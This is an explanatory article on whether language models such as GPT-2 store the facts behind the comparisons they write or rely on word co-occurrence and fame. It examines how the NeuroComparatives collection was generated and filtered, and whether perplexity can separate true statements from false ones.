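# Do Language Models Know the Comparisons They Generate? Stored Knowledge, Word Co-occurrence and How to Tell Them Apart

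## What would it mean for a language model to know a comparison?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. It writes by picking one of those words, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Language models readily write comparisons, for instance that the Nile is longer than the Danube, or that motorcycles have lower fuel consumption than cars. Many of these comparisons are true, and researchers disagree about why. A model could write the same sentence about the Nile and the Danube because it stored something about each river during training, or because it learned only which words and names tend to appear together.

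Formally, a model breaks the probability of a text into a chain of next-word probabilities. For a text made up of the symbols s₁ to sₙ (words or pieces of words),

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it that are also known as weights, so that real text gets a higher probability. Truth does not appear in the formula. "Brazil is larger than France" gets a high probability if it is a likely thing to find in text like the training text, and the formula leaves open how the parameters bring that about.

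Much of the early work on generated comparisons used GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe four versions, with 117 million to 1,542 million parameters. They trained the models on 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. They removed Wikipedia pages, so if GPT-2 learned the areas of countries at all, it learned them from other pages.

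GPT-2 was a weak model by present standards. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports "world modeling failures" such as fires that burn under water. In one of its more confident errors, GPT-2 named California as the largest US state by land mass, with a probability of 59.2%. The correct answer is Alaska. California has the most people of any state and appears on a great many web pages, so a model that relied on counts of mentions would make this sort of mistake, although Radford and colleagues did not test that explanation.

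Co-occurrence is how often words or names appear near each other in text. The simplest way to measure it is to count neighbouring words, such as how many times "yellow" comes directly before "banana". Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that "green" comes before "banana" more often than "yellow" does in the Google Books collection. A program that had only these counts would get the colour of bananas wrong.

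### The parts of a comparison, and three claims about it

A comparative statement ranks two entities on some attribute. In "Compared to cars, motorcycles have lower fuel consumption", the entities are cars and motorcycles, the attribute is fuel consumption, and the direction is "lower". *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents the underlying question as a triple (d, e₁, e₂) of an attribute d and two entities e₁ and e₂. Each entity has a value v on that attribute, and the right answer to "which is larger?" is the entity with the larger v. The answer to "which is smaller?" depends on the same two values but is the other entity.

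A particular river or country has roughly one value for a property such as length or area, but a kind of thing, such as a car, comes in many sizes. In *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?*, Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2016) therefore gave each kind of object a log-normal distribution of sizes, which rules out negative sizes and treats "twice as big" and "half as big" as equally large differences. They also mention earlier systems that looked up sizes with web searches and greatly underestimated the size of cars, because the searches returned the dimensions of toy cars. A comparison between kinds is about typical members, and it is harder to mark as right or wrong than a comparison between two rivers.

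Someone who credits a model with knowing that Brazil is larger than France may be making any of three claims:

- The statement is true.
- The model holds attribute values for both countries that make it true.
- The model used those values to produce the statement.

Whether a model's comparison is true, whether the model has stored the two values, and whether it compared them to answer are separate questions. Choosing by coin toss gives a true statement half the time without using any values. A model might produce the areas of France and Brazil on request and still choose the larger country without comparing them, much as a person who could recite the figures may answer from a vague impression. A model can also compare its stored values correctly and give a false answer because one of them is wrong. If training had left it with an area of 400,000 square kilometres for Brazil, it would answer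 that France is larger.

The values don't have to be accurate either. A model that stores France's area as 400,000 square kilometres and Brazil's as five million is far off on both, but still ranks them correctly because Brazil is actually about fifteen times as large. France and Germany, at roughly 552,000 and 358,000 square kilometres, leave much less room for error. So a model can hold the values more or less accurately, and how accurate they must be depends on the pair.

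Stored knowledge here means information about an entity that is in a model's weights and that the model can use across different questions and wordings. A model that completes one sentence about Brazil correctly but fails when the same question is worded differently does not have stored knowledge in this sense.

### France and Brazil

Chan and colleagues use France and Brazil to illustrate the strategies whose rise and fall they tracked during training. France covers about 552,000 square kilometres and Brazil 8.51 million. But France appears about three times as often in the text used to train OLMo-2, a family of models with openly available training data, with 211.5 million mentions to Brazil's 67.3 million. The table gives the answers that a few simple rules would produce.

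| Rule | France and Brazil: which is larger? | Brazil and France: which is larger? | France and Brazil: which is smaller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the name with more mentions | France | France | France |
| Pick the name that comes first | France | Brazil | France |
| Pick the name that comes last | Brazil | France | Brazil |
| Compare the areas | Brazil | Brazil | France |

Every rule in the table is right at least once. A model that always picks the last name gets the first question right, and goes wrong once someone swaps the names or asks for the smaller country instead. The mentions rule fails on "larger" in both orders and then succeeds on "smaller", for no good reason. (A slightly cleverer rule, which takes fame as a stand-in for size, would switch to Brazil in the last column and be wrong everywhere.)

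Mentions and position are both shortcuts, cues that often point to the right answer but are not what makes it right. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds another, word association. If a river's name often appears near the word "longest", a model can favour that river without having any figure for its length.

### Why a true answer is weak evidence

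France and Brazil are an unusual pair, chosen because the more famous country is the smaller one. Across 215 countries and territories, Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between mentions and area, both on a logarithmic scale. If the two logarithms followed a joint normal distribution, the more-mentioned country would also be the larger one in ½ + arcsin(0.62)/π of random pairs, or about 71%. Mention counts are too lopsided for this to be more than a rough estimate. But it suggests that a model could appear moderately well informed, scoring about 70%, by picking the more-mentioned country without any information about area.

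The same arithmetic shows that a single right answer is weak evidence that a model knows a comparison. Suppose one model always compares areas correctly and another always picks the more-mentioned name. On a random pair, the first is only about 1.4 times as likely as the second to be right. Both would be right about China and Luxembourg, which have 441 million and 6.8 million mentions in the same training text. Only the first would be right about France and Brazil, because Brazil is larger but France is mentioned more often. Asking in both orders also rules out models that choose a name by its position in the question. But a model that compared populations, for example, would still pass, because Brazil has about three times as many people as France.

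Some attributes are even harder to separate from fame than area is. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of Mount Everest, which is famous because it is the tallest peak, and whose name probably appears near the word "tallest" more often than any other mountain's. Another of their attributes, a celebrity's number of followers, is practically a measure of fame.

### Why memorised sentences are not enough

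A model may repeat comparisons from its training text when a pair is often compared, but most pairs are probably not compared there at all. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entities, so the 999 rivers that Lehmann and colleagues collected form 498,501 pairs. They assert, without counting, that most pairs in their ten sets of entities are not directly compared anywhere on the Web, which seems likely given how many pairs there are.

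Chan and colleagues tested this more directly by training a small model on text that included country comparisons, but withholding a random fifth of the pairs (4,644 of 23,220). By late in training, the countries' true areas were about as important for predicting the model's choices on the withheld pairs as on the pairs included in training. Every country was familiar from other comparisons, so the model could have inferred a ranking from those, though even a ranking is more than a list of sentences.

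Reporting bias also makes comparisons scarce in print, especially obvious ones. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term for the mismatch between how common things are and how often people write about them. In a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. They explain this using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. Everyone knows that people breathe, so they rarely mention it. People also prefer to write about what interests them.

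Their accident figures show how this can reverse a comparison. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, and a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash per mile travelled. Yet phrases for plane crashes were more than twice as frequent in the web text as phrases for motorcycle crashes, so a system that ranked the two by counting phrases would wrongly rank plane crashes as more common.

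Bagherinezhad and colleagues point out that one is unlikely to find a sentence stating that a car is bigger than an orange. People rarely write down such obvious facts, but they often imply them, as when someone mentions leaving an orange in the car. The lack of explicit comparisons matters less for countries or rivers, because reference works give the area of France on one page and that of Brazil on another, and a model could in principle compare the two figures. Whether models recover what people leave unsaid has to be tested by experiment, and the results have changed as models have grown.

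Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the 2013 tests on the largest GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. They compared the models' scores for everyday and rare actions with estimates of how often people really do these things. The models gave some weight to every action, including ones that the raw word counts missed, and did better than the counts on blinking and eating. They did worse on thinking and breathing, and exaggerated dying even more than the text did. Overall, the models' scores were further from the estimates than the counts were (3.77 for GPT-2 against 2.94, where zero is a perfect match). GPT-2 had therefore learned some unstated facts but also made the bias in its sources worse. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports something similar for colour, where models' outputs matched the skewed text more closely than human perception.

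Larger models can do better than word counts. Liu and colleagues asked models for the typical colour of 521 objects. Choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books gave 36.3% correct, and GPT-2 got 36.1%. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got 64.9% when given five worked examples. For objects with one usual colour, such as carrots, it got 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for counting. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to human judgement, while their match with the word counts levelled off or fell. This is good evidence that large models don't merely repeat words that often appear next to each other, but weaker evidence that they don't rely on other cues in text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer passages may state the typical colour in ways that a count of two- and three-word phrases misses.

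Scaling up does not always overcome reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that link images with text. Captions rarely mention which object is to the left of another, and the researchers estimated that genuine spatial descriptions make up about 0.1% of a very large web collection. Openly documented models trained on that collection scored between 26% and 31% on spatial questions with four options, whatever their size. Several commercial models scored above 90%, but their makers do not publish the training data, so we cannot tell whether size or better-chosen captions made the difference.

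### Two views of what models contain

Lehmann and colleagues describe the wider dispute as one between a world-model view and a statistical-parrot view. On the world-model view, a model learns structured knowledge of the world during training and can apply it when a prompt calls for it. On the parrot view, the output depends largely on surface cues. The parrot name comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots".

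Sceptics argue from how a language model is trained: it learns to predict the next word in text, and has never seen or measured a river. Bender and Alex Hanna wrote in 2025 that such models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent", a claim that Lupyan (2025) quotes and rejects in *Large language models have learned to use language*. Sceptics can add that the shortcuts for comparisons are easy to learn and usually work, so next-word training does little to push a model beyond them. GPT-2's answer about California fits this account well.

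The reply is that the training material does not determine what a model ends up containing. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) compares the sceptical inference to concluding that humans, who learn language from sound, can represent only patterns of sound. Knowing the areas of countries would help a model predict a good deal of text, so training somewhat favours storing them. This shows that a model could store these values, but not that any particular model does, let alone that it uses them when asked about France and Brazil.

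How far the two sides disagree depends on how broadly "surface statistics" is defined. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues against the strong claim that co-occurrence, surface-level syntax and similar patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. But a model can only have learned Brazil's area from text in which "Brazil" appears near "8.5 million square kilometres", which is also a co-occurrence. The useful distinction is between an association that makes "larger" more likely in one sentence and a value that the model links to Brazil and can use for any question about its size.

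Lehmann and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that the truth lies between the two views. One model could compare values for some pairs and rely on fame for others. The views predict different mistakes. A model that compares imprecise areas should make mistakes on countries of similar size, whichever is more famous. A model that relies on how often countries are mentioned should make mistakes when a small country is well known and a large one is not, however large the difference in area.

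## How were millions of comparisons drawn from GPT-2?

In *NeuroComparatives*, Howard, Wang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2 to write 8.7 million comparisons between everyday things, such as blenders and food processors, the largest collection of comparisons at the time. They used GPT-2 XL, the biggest version, because they could change how it selects words, which OpenAI's interface to the much larger GPT-3 did not allow. The paper's 2024 revision also draws comparisons from newer models such as LLaMA.

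The researchers chose pairs of things to compare, had GPT-2 write 300 candidate sentences about each pair, and discarded nearly all of them. They did not check the sentences against a reference work, so the collection's accuracy depends on GPT-2 and the other models that filtered its output.

### The earlier method: searching the web

Until then the main source of comparisons was WebChild, a database built from sentences people had already written. In *Acquiring Comparative Commonsense Knowledge from the Web*, Tandon, de Melo and Weikum searched about 1.24 billion English web pages for a noun phrase, a form of "to be" with a comparative adjective, and a second noun phrase, as in "cars are faster than bikes". They counted "bikes are not faster than cars" as the same claim. They found 1,064,066 distinct comparisons, about one for every 1,160 pages. The pattern misses many ways of comparing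 things, but the low yield fits with how rarely people write down obvious comparisons.

Tandon and colleagues then matched each word to a sense in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, to separate "cooler" meaning lower in temperature from "cooler" meaning more fashionable. When web pages contained conflicting claims about which thing was faster or heavier, the researchers counted the sentences supporting each claim and kept the more frequent one.

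Every entry of this kind comes from something a person wrote, so the method produces no entries for pairs that nobody has compared. In the later version of WebChild that Howard and colleagues examined, about 80% of the pairs had only one comparison, while "man" and "woman" had more than 10,000. GPT-2 will finish a sentence about any two things, whether or not anyone has compared them in print.

### Choosing what to compare

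Howard and colleagues wanted pairs that someone might sensibly compare, such as red wine and white wine, so they paired entities only within a class. They took their classes from Wikidata, a public database, going up to two levels below "physical object" and "artificial physical object". This gave them 23,000 entities in about 1,500 classes. Many classes were incomplete, so they used a program called CategoryBuilder to add the 100 most closely related terms to each, which raised the total to 40,000 entities.

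Some of these were obscure, such as "home keg tapper" among the home appliances. The researchers dropped every entity that appeared fewer than 100 times in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI had not released. That left 568 classes and 15,476 entities. They paired up the entities in each class to make prompts, then removed 30% of the prompts with a filter based on perplexity (how improbable a text is under GPT-2), leaving 1,741,962.

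The 100-mention threshold makes it likely that each name appeared in GPT-2's training data. But the count only tracks strings of letters, and the same string can mean different things. For example, the released data (*NeuroComparatives* on Hugging Face) lists "sou" as a food. A sou is an old French coin, and its plural probably passed the threshold because of "sous vide" and "sous chef".

Some of the classes are odd. Taxis and toys appear together as amusement rides, and air purifiers appear with graffiti under "suiting". The terms that CategoryBuilder added probably cause much of this, since it added 100 to each class, while Wikidata supplied only about 15 entities per class on average.

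### A template that lets the entity change

For each pair, GPT-2 received a prompt of the form "Compared to X, Y", such as "Compared to cherries, peaches", and had to finish the sentence. The template names both entities, so GPT-2 only had to say something about the second. Howard and colleagues report that they tried other templates and found this one "most consistent at generating valid comparisons". They give no figures for the others, so we don't know how much better this one was. Another template might have produced more accurate statements, or less accurate ones.

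The template fixes the entities and lets GPT-2 choose the attribute as well as the direction, whereas in the France and Brazil example someone asks about area and the model has to pick a country. GPT-2 can therefore keep to comparisons that are easy to make about almost anything. The most common one in the collection is "more expensive", at 4% of the total.

Each pair seems to appear in only one order, since the two names are in alphabetical order in 19 of the 20 pairs in Hugging Face's preview. The collection therefore can't show whether GPT-2 would contradict itself if someone swapped the names, which is one of the simplest tests for a position shortcut.

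A more serious weakness is that the template doesn't mark where the second name ends, so GPT-2 can add to it. "Compared to admirals, command" became "Compared to admirals, command staff officers are generally younger". The other four statements released for this pair are about command officers, commandos and (twice) commando pilots, so none of the five compares admirals with command. Because GPT-2 processes text as pieces of words, it can even extend a word that looked finished. "Compared to orbit, stars" led to three statements about starships and one about starspots.

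This is common in the preview, where 54 of the 100 statements extend the second name into a longer phrase or a different word. Some of the changes are slight, such as "subway" to "subway trains", and the preview may not be typical of the whole collection. Grammar seems to explain much of the pattern. In English, a plural such as "vials" usually ends a name, while "peanut butter" or "graffiti" can easily be followed by another noun. Eight of the nine second names without a plural ending changed at least once, compared with four of the eleven that had one.

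A statement about command staff officers may well be true, but it is no evidence of what GPT-2 stored about "command". The meaning can also change while the name stays the same. The data lists "g0" and "k0" as traffic signs, but in one completion k0s have a higher "DPS output", a video game term for damage per second.

### Making GPT-2 write a comparison

Without constraints, GPT-2 might finish the prompt with a story or a piece of dialogue. Howard and colleagues prevented this by changing the decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. They adapted the method in *NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020), which searches for probable sentences that contain certain words and avoid others.

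The method has a large effect on what a model writes. Lu and colleagues tested it on a task in which a model must write a sentence using a given set of words, such as "dog", "frisbee" and "catch". With the same weights and no training on the task, GPT-2 included 8.3% of the required words under ordinary decoding and 96.0% under NeuroLogic. So GPT-2 produced millions of neat comparisons mostly because of the decoder, and only their content is evidence about GPT-2.

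Howard and colleagues set four kinds of requirement:

- Each sentence must contain a particular auxiliary verb, such as "are", "have" or "would", and a particular adverb, such as "typically", "often" or "always".
- It must avoid certain punctuation marks, pronouns and connecting words, such as "I", "because" and "however". The researchers banned these to discourage conversation and storytelling.
- It must contain a comparative adjective. At each step the decoder promotes the five that GPT-2 finds most probable, from a list of 290 that includes "cheaper" and "more" but also "tenther" and "nexter".
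- These parts must come in a suitable order, though some may occupy more than one position. Both "are generally larger" and "generally are larger" occur in the released data.

The banned words include "not", "same", "similar" and "than", which made it hard for GPT-2 to write that two things are alike or that neither is larger. The procedure therefore pushes it towards ranking every pair, including pairs about which it has stored nothing useful.

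For a prompt x, the decoder looks for the completion

ŷ = arg max_y [ p(y | x) − λ Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼ) ],

where Cⱼ is 1 if the sentence meets requirement j and 0 if it does not. In words, it looks for the most probable sentence after subtracting a large penalty, λ, for every requirement the sentence fails. There is no term for truth here either.

Checking every possible sentence would take far too long, so the decoder builds up several at once. Take the prompt "Compared to train tickets, airline tickets", in a pass that requires "are" and "generally":

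1. The decoder keeps 15 unfinished sentences. GPT-2 gives a probability to every word piece that could come next in each of them.
2. The decoder drops any continuation that uses a banned word, because nothing written later can undo that. It also drops those that are too improbable or too far behind in meeting the requirements.
3. It groups the rest by the requirements they have permanently met, and takes the best from each group in turn. Otherwise sentences that had met only the easy requirements could crowd out the others.
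4. Within a group, it ranks sentences by the logarithm of their probability, plus a bonus for having begun a required phrase.

"Airline tickets are generally more" contains the first word of "more expensive" but still lacks the adjective, so it gets half the full bonus of 1.25. With natural logarithms, that half bonus can rank it above a candidate up to about 1.9 times as probable.

"Cheaper" would also have met the requirement. The choice between "cheaper" and "more expensive" depends largely on GPT-2's probabilities, which would reflect any knowledge of ticket prices. But GPT-2 would make the same choice if it had only learned that "expensive" often appears near "airline tickets".

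The requirements are penalties rather than strict rules, so some sentences that don't meet them get through. For example, the released data includes "Compared to pine woods, planks of wood are very stiff", which has no comparative adjective.

### What "typically" and "often" do to a claim

The required adverbs change when a sentence is true. Cohen's *Generics, Frequency Adverbs, and Probability* analyses such adverbs as claims about probability. "Birds always fly" requires that the probability of an arbitrary bird flying is 1, while "birds usually fly" requires only that it is above 0.5. Adding an adverb can also make a false sentence true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, "books are paperbacks" is false, but "books are often paperbacks" is true.

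For a comparison between two kinds of thing, one natural reading is about a random member of each. If sizes follow log-normal distributions, as in the work on elephants and butterflies, the probability that a random Y is larger than a random X is

P(Y > X) = Φ((μ_Y − μ_X) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of size, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the difference between the means is half the combined spread in the denominator. The probability is then about 69%. "Ys are generally larger" is true and "Ys are always larger" is false. "Ys are often smaller" is arguably true as well, because it holds 31% of the time.

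A comparison with "often" can therefore be true very easily, and one with "may" even more easily. It is hard to imagine what would refute the released statement that water reservoirs "may be of higher quality" than exchangers. "Generally" and "typically" weaken a comparison less, because a plain comparison is already a fairly weak claim. Nickel (2010), in *Generic Comparisons*, argues that sentences such as "girls do better than boys in grade school" have relatively weak truth conditions even without an adverb.

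The adverbs may at least make the statements easier to judge. When Cohen informally asked people whether "birds fly" is true, many hesitated and mentioned penguins, but almost everyone accepted "birds usually fly".

For every pair, the decoder required "always" in some passes and "often" in others, so the adverbs don't show GPT-2's own estimate of how often something holds. GPT-2's probabilities did influence which versions survived the later filters, but a model can assign a higher probability to a sentence with "often" simply because the phrase is common.

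### From 522 million candidates to 8.7 million

Howard and colleagues ran the decoder 30 times for each pair, with a different combination of verb and adverb each time, and kept ten sentences from each run. Their appendix lists only five verbs and five adverbs, which make 25 combinations. "Can" is frequent in the released data and may be the missing sixth verb. The work took about five weeks on 64 graphics processors. The table shows roughly how many candidates remained after each filter, calculated from the percentages the researchers give.

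| Stage | Share left | Statements | Per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100% | 522 million | 300 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 17% | 89 million | 51 |
| After grouping by verb, adverb and adjective | 9% | 47 million | 27 |
| After the contradiction filter | 5% | 26 million | 15 |
| Best five for each pair | 1.7% | 8.7 million | 5 |

To remove near-duplicates, the researchers used a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. They clustered the sentences using these lists and kept one from each cluster. They then grouped the remaining sentences by verb, adverb and adjective, and kept one from each group. In both steps, and in the final choice of five, they kept the sentences with the best score, which is based on the probability GPT-2 gives each sentence.

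The final count is 8,709,810, exactly five times the number of prompts. Every pair received five statements, including the traffic signs g0 and k0. The filters compare sentences about the same pair with one another, so they cannot identify pairs for which GPT-2 has too little stored knowledge to make a comparison.

### The contradiction filter

GPT-2 often contradicts itself, generating one sentence that says something is cheaper and another that says it is more expensive. Howard and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model that others had trained to classify whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, to find these contradictions. They discarded a statement if it contradicted more than half of the other statements about the same pair. To avoid false alarms, they counted a contradiction only when the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.99.

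Suppose three sentences say that airline tickets cost more than train tickets and two say that they cost less. The filter removes the two sentences in the minority because each conflicts with three others and agrees with one. It keeps the other three because each conflicts with two and agrees with two. WebChild settles disagreements in a similar way, but its votes come from many web pages instead of one model.

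A majority vote helps only if GPT-2 is right about a pair more often than it is wrong. If GPT-2 usually wrote that France is larger than Brazil, the vote would make the data less accurate by removing the few correct sentences. The vote is also a poor measure of how strongly GPT-2 favors one answer, because the researchers had already removed near-duplicates. A claim that GPT-2 made 50 times in similar words might have only a few votes left.

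Some conflicts remain in the released data, which contains one statement that stewed eggs are "often smaller" than bird's nests and another that they "generally are larger". The classifier may have missed this conflict or assigned it a probability below 99%. But the adverbs make the two statements compatible, so even a perfect classifier would have kept both. The classifier also can't catch a false claim about an attribute that no other sentence mentions, because nothing contradicts it.

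### The discriminator

Howard and colleagues also built an optional last filter, which they call a knowledge discriminator. They paid crowd workers to judge 10,000 generated statements, each about a different pair. They trained another RoBERTa model on 80% of these judgements to predict whether people would accept or reject a statement, and kept the rest to check it. The model gives each statement a probability of rejection, and users can choose the cutoff. Keeping only the fifth of the collection with the lowest probabilities of rejection leaves about 1.74 million statements.

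The discriminator had a precision of 0.589 and a recall of 0.642 on the held-out judgements, presumably for detecting bad statements. If so, about six in ten of the statements it flagged were bad, and it caught nearly two thirds of the bad ones.

Workers could reject a statement for being false, incoherent, too vague or too subjective. The discriminator can therefore improve the collection by removing sentences like "video chats generally have higher levels" without getting any better at identifying which of two things is heavier. When it does remove false statements, it relies on the workers' judgements and on whatever RoBERTa learned in its own training, so the improvement isn't evidence that GPT-2 knew which statements were true.

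## Can perplexity filter out false comparisons?

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens (the words, word pieces and punctuation marks that the model reads), it is

PPL = [ 1/p(s₁) × 1/p(s₂ | s₁) × … × 1/p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁) ]^(1/n).

If a model gives the four words of "Elephants are very large" probabilities of 0.001, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, their product is one in a million. The sentence's perplexity is then the fourth root of a million, or about 32. This means that, on average, each word was as hard to predict as a random pick from about 32 equally likely words.

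Perplexity may be a weak filter for false comparisons because it averages over all the words in a sentence, while the truth of a comparison often depends on only one. It may still help, since a model trained on mostly true text should assign lower perplexity to true sentences than to false ones.

"Compared to France, Brazil is larger." and "Compared to France, Brazil is smaller." each have eight tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. If, to use made-up numbers, "larger" is 1.5 times as likely as "smaller" and the other tokens are equally likely in both sentences, the false sentence's perplexity is higher by a factor of 1.5^(1/8), or about 5%. If "Tuvalu" is 1,000 times less likely than "Brazil" after "Compared to France," and nothing else changes, replacing Brazil with Tuvalu multiplies the perplexity by 1,000^(1/8), or about 2.4. Any cutoff that removed the false sentence about Brazil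 would therefore almost certainly also remove the true sentence "Compared to France, Tuvalu is smaller."

Differences between real sentences can be larger than 5%. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* that the smallest GPT-2 gives "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" a perplexity of 97, and the same sentence with "helps" instead of "prevents" a perplexity of 201. Part of this gap may come from wording, since "prevents the spread of" is a stock phrase and "helps the spread of" is slightly awkward. A true sentence about Beyoncé being a famous singer has a perplexity of 23, so the ratio between the two true sentences (about 4) is larger than the ratio between the true and false sentences about washing hands (about 2).

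### Where NeuroComparatives used model probabilities

Howard and colleagues used GPT-2 XL's perplexity to try to filter out prompts that were disfluent or made no sense, removing 30% of all prompts (roughly 750,000 of 2.5 million). At this stage a prompt was only "Compared to cherries, peaches", which makes no claim that could be true or false. Since the template is always the same, a prompt's perplexity depends on how common the two names are and how well the second follows the first. The filter can remove odd pairings, though it missed the traffic signs g0 and k0.

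The perplexity filter might still make the collection more accurate indirectly, because GPT-2's training data probably contains a lot about things whose names are common and often appear together. But Howard and colleagues give no human ratings for comparisons made from the discarded prompts, so nobody knows whether this effect exists or how large it is.

To choose among the finished sentences, the researchers used a different score,

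S = (1 / N^0.1) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens in the sentence. With an exponent of 1 instead of 0.1, S would be the average log probability and would rank sentences exactly as perplexity does. With 0.1 it is close to the plain total, which falls with every extra token, so it strongly favours short sentences.

Suppose a sentence has ten tokens with an average log probability of −2. Its total is −20 and its score is −15.9. An eleventh token of the same kind lowers the score by 1.4, whereas replacing "larger" with a word that is 1.5 times less likely lowers it by only 0.3. Being one word shorter therefore counts for more than four times as much as having the more likely direction. (S does have one advantage over the prompt filter. It compares sentences about the same pair, so rare names mostly cancel out.)

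For sentences written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, Howard and colleagues replaced S with a length-penalised perplexity, again from GPT-2 XL. It is odd to use a much weaker model to filter GPT-4's sentences. If the pairs had included US states, GPT-2's mistake about California could easily have caused the filter to discard a correct GPT-4 sentence about Alaska. GPT-2 is probably good enough to check whether GPT-4's sentences are fluent, but they hardly need a fluency check.

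### The test on similar concepts

The only direct test of the prompt filter measures whether it can recognise things of the same kind. It is part of *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a set of tests of what models have learned about concepts. In one task, a model sees an entity and must choose which of 21 candidates is most similar in kind. For the football club Inter Milan, the right answer is another club, the Pohang Steelers. The city of Milan is a tempting wrong answer because its name often appears near "Inter Milan". Peng and colleagues removed questions that a program could solve from word vectors, which largely reflect co-occurrence. Random guessing gets 4.8% right, and ordinary people get 79.5%.

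Howard and colleagues put each candidate into their "Compared to X, Y" template and picked the one with the best length-penalised perplexity. GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 11.3% to 13.44% on the development questions and from 11.7% to 13.3% on the test questions. The test gain amounts to about 60 more right answers out of 3,909 questions, and the model still got nearly 87% wrong.

This result may slightly understate how well the filter works. Picking the best of 21 candidates is harder than dropping the worst 30% of prompts, and the task leaves out questions that co-occurrence would solve, though co-occurrence is probably the cue the filter relies on most. But even a perfect result would only show that the filter can match clubs with clubs. No candidate makes a claim about which club is older or richer, so the test doesn't measure whether the filter can catch false comparisons.

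### Do fluent prompts get better answers?

The best argument for filtering prompts is that a model does better on text that resembles its training data. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with about 100 or more versions of the prompt for each of several tasks. When OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, sorted news articles by topic, "What is this piece of news regarding?" gave 40.9% accuracy and "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" gave 71.2%. Across all 108 prompts, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.77, so less surprising prompts tended to give higher accuracy.

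The pattern held for most tasks, but for film reviews, OPT gave the right label a slightly higher probability after the more surprising prompts. Gonen and colleagues also tried using the three prompts with the lowest perplexity. Compared with prompts written by hand, this raised average accuracy by 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 points for another large model, Bloom. On the news task, however, it lowered Bloom's accuracy by 12.5 points.

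In *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019) similarly used likelihood to choose how to word a fact. They generated several sentences for each triple, such as (musician, capable of, play musical instrument), and kept the one with the highest log-likelihood under GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2 gave "a musician can play a musical instrument" a log-likelihood of −2.9, compared with −5.7 for "musician can playing musical instrument". They then used another model, BERT, to judge whether the triple was valid. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.2 with a single fixed template and 78.8 when they used GPT-2 to choose the wording.

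Feldman and colleagues used a separate score from BERT, not GPT-2's likelihood, to tell true triples from false ones. That score measured how much more likely one half of a triple became once the model was given the other half. Their result is good evidence that fluent wording helps, but it is not evidence that a fluent claim is true.

Both studies also differ from NeuroComparatives in what they varied. Gonen and colleagues averaged each prompt's perplexity over the same 1,000 inputs, so only the wording could change the average. NeuroComparatives kept the wording and changed the names. A low perplexity there means the names are familiar, so it's not obvious that the earlier findings carry over.

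A study closer to their situation suggests the opposite. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, tested 16 BERT-type models on filling in missing facts. Some prompts were natural sentences from sources such as Wikipedia, and others put different names into one fixed template, such as a person's name followed by "born" and a blank. Lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on natural sentences but, to the researchers' surprise, with lower accuracy on templates.

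The same study also supports the idea that natural text helps. On one set of facts, the larger BERT was right 72% of the time with natural sentences and 30% with templates, although natural sentences can contain extra clues. A fluent template may therefore help. But once the template is fixed, there is little reason to expect that discarding its more surprising versions will leave more accurate answers. This evidence comes from BERT-style models filling in blanks, and a firm conclusion would require repeating the test on comparisons.

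### Are likely statements more often true?

Perplexity has a better chance of detecting falsehood when it is measured on a finished statement. Lee and colleagues built a fact-checker that only compares a claim's perplexity with a cutoff. They set the cutoff using 50 labelled claims and tested it on claims based on Wikipedia, half of which were supported. GPT-2 XL got 73.7% right when the relevant evidence preceded the claim. Without the evidence, it got 56.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

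Perplexity did better on 172 scientific claims about COVID-19, classifying 73.4% correctly even without evidence. Always answering "unsupported" would have scored 58.7%. But GPT-2 predates the disease and cannot have stored any facts about it. The model may have drawn on general medical knowledge, or myths about drinking bleach may be worded differently from public health advice.

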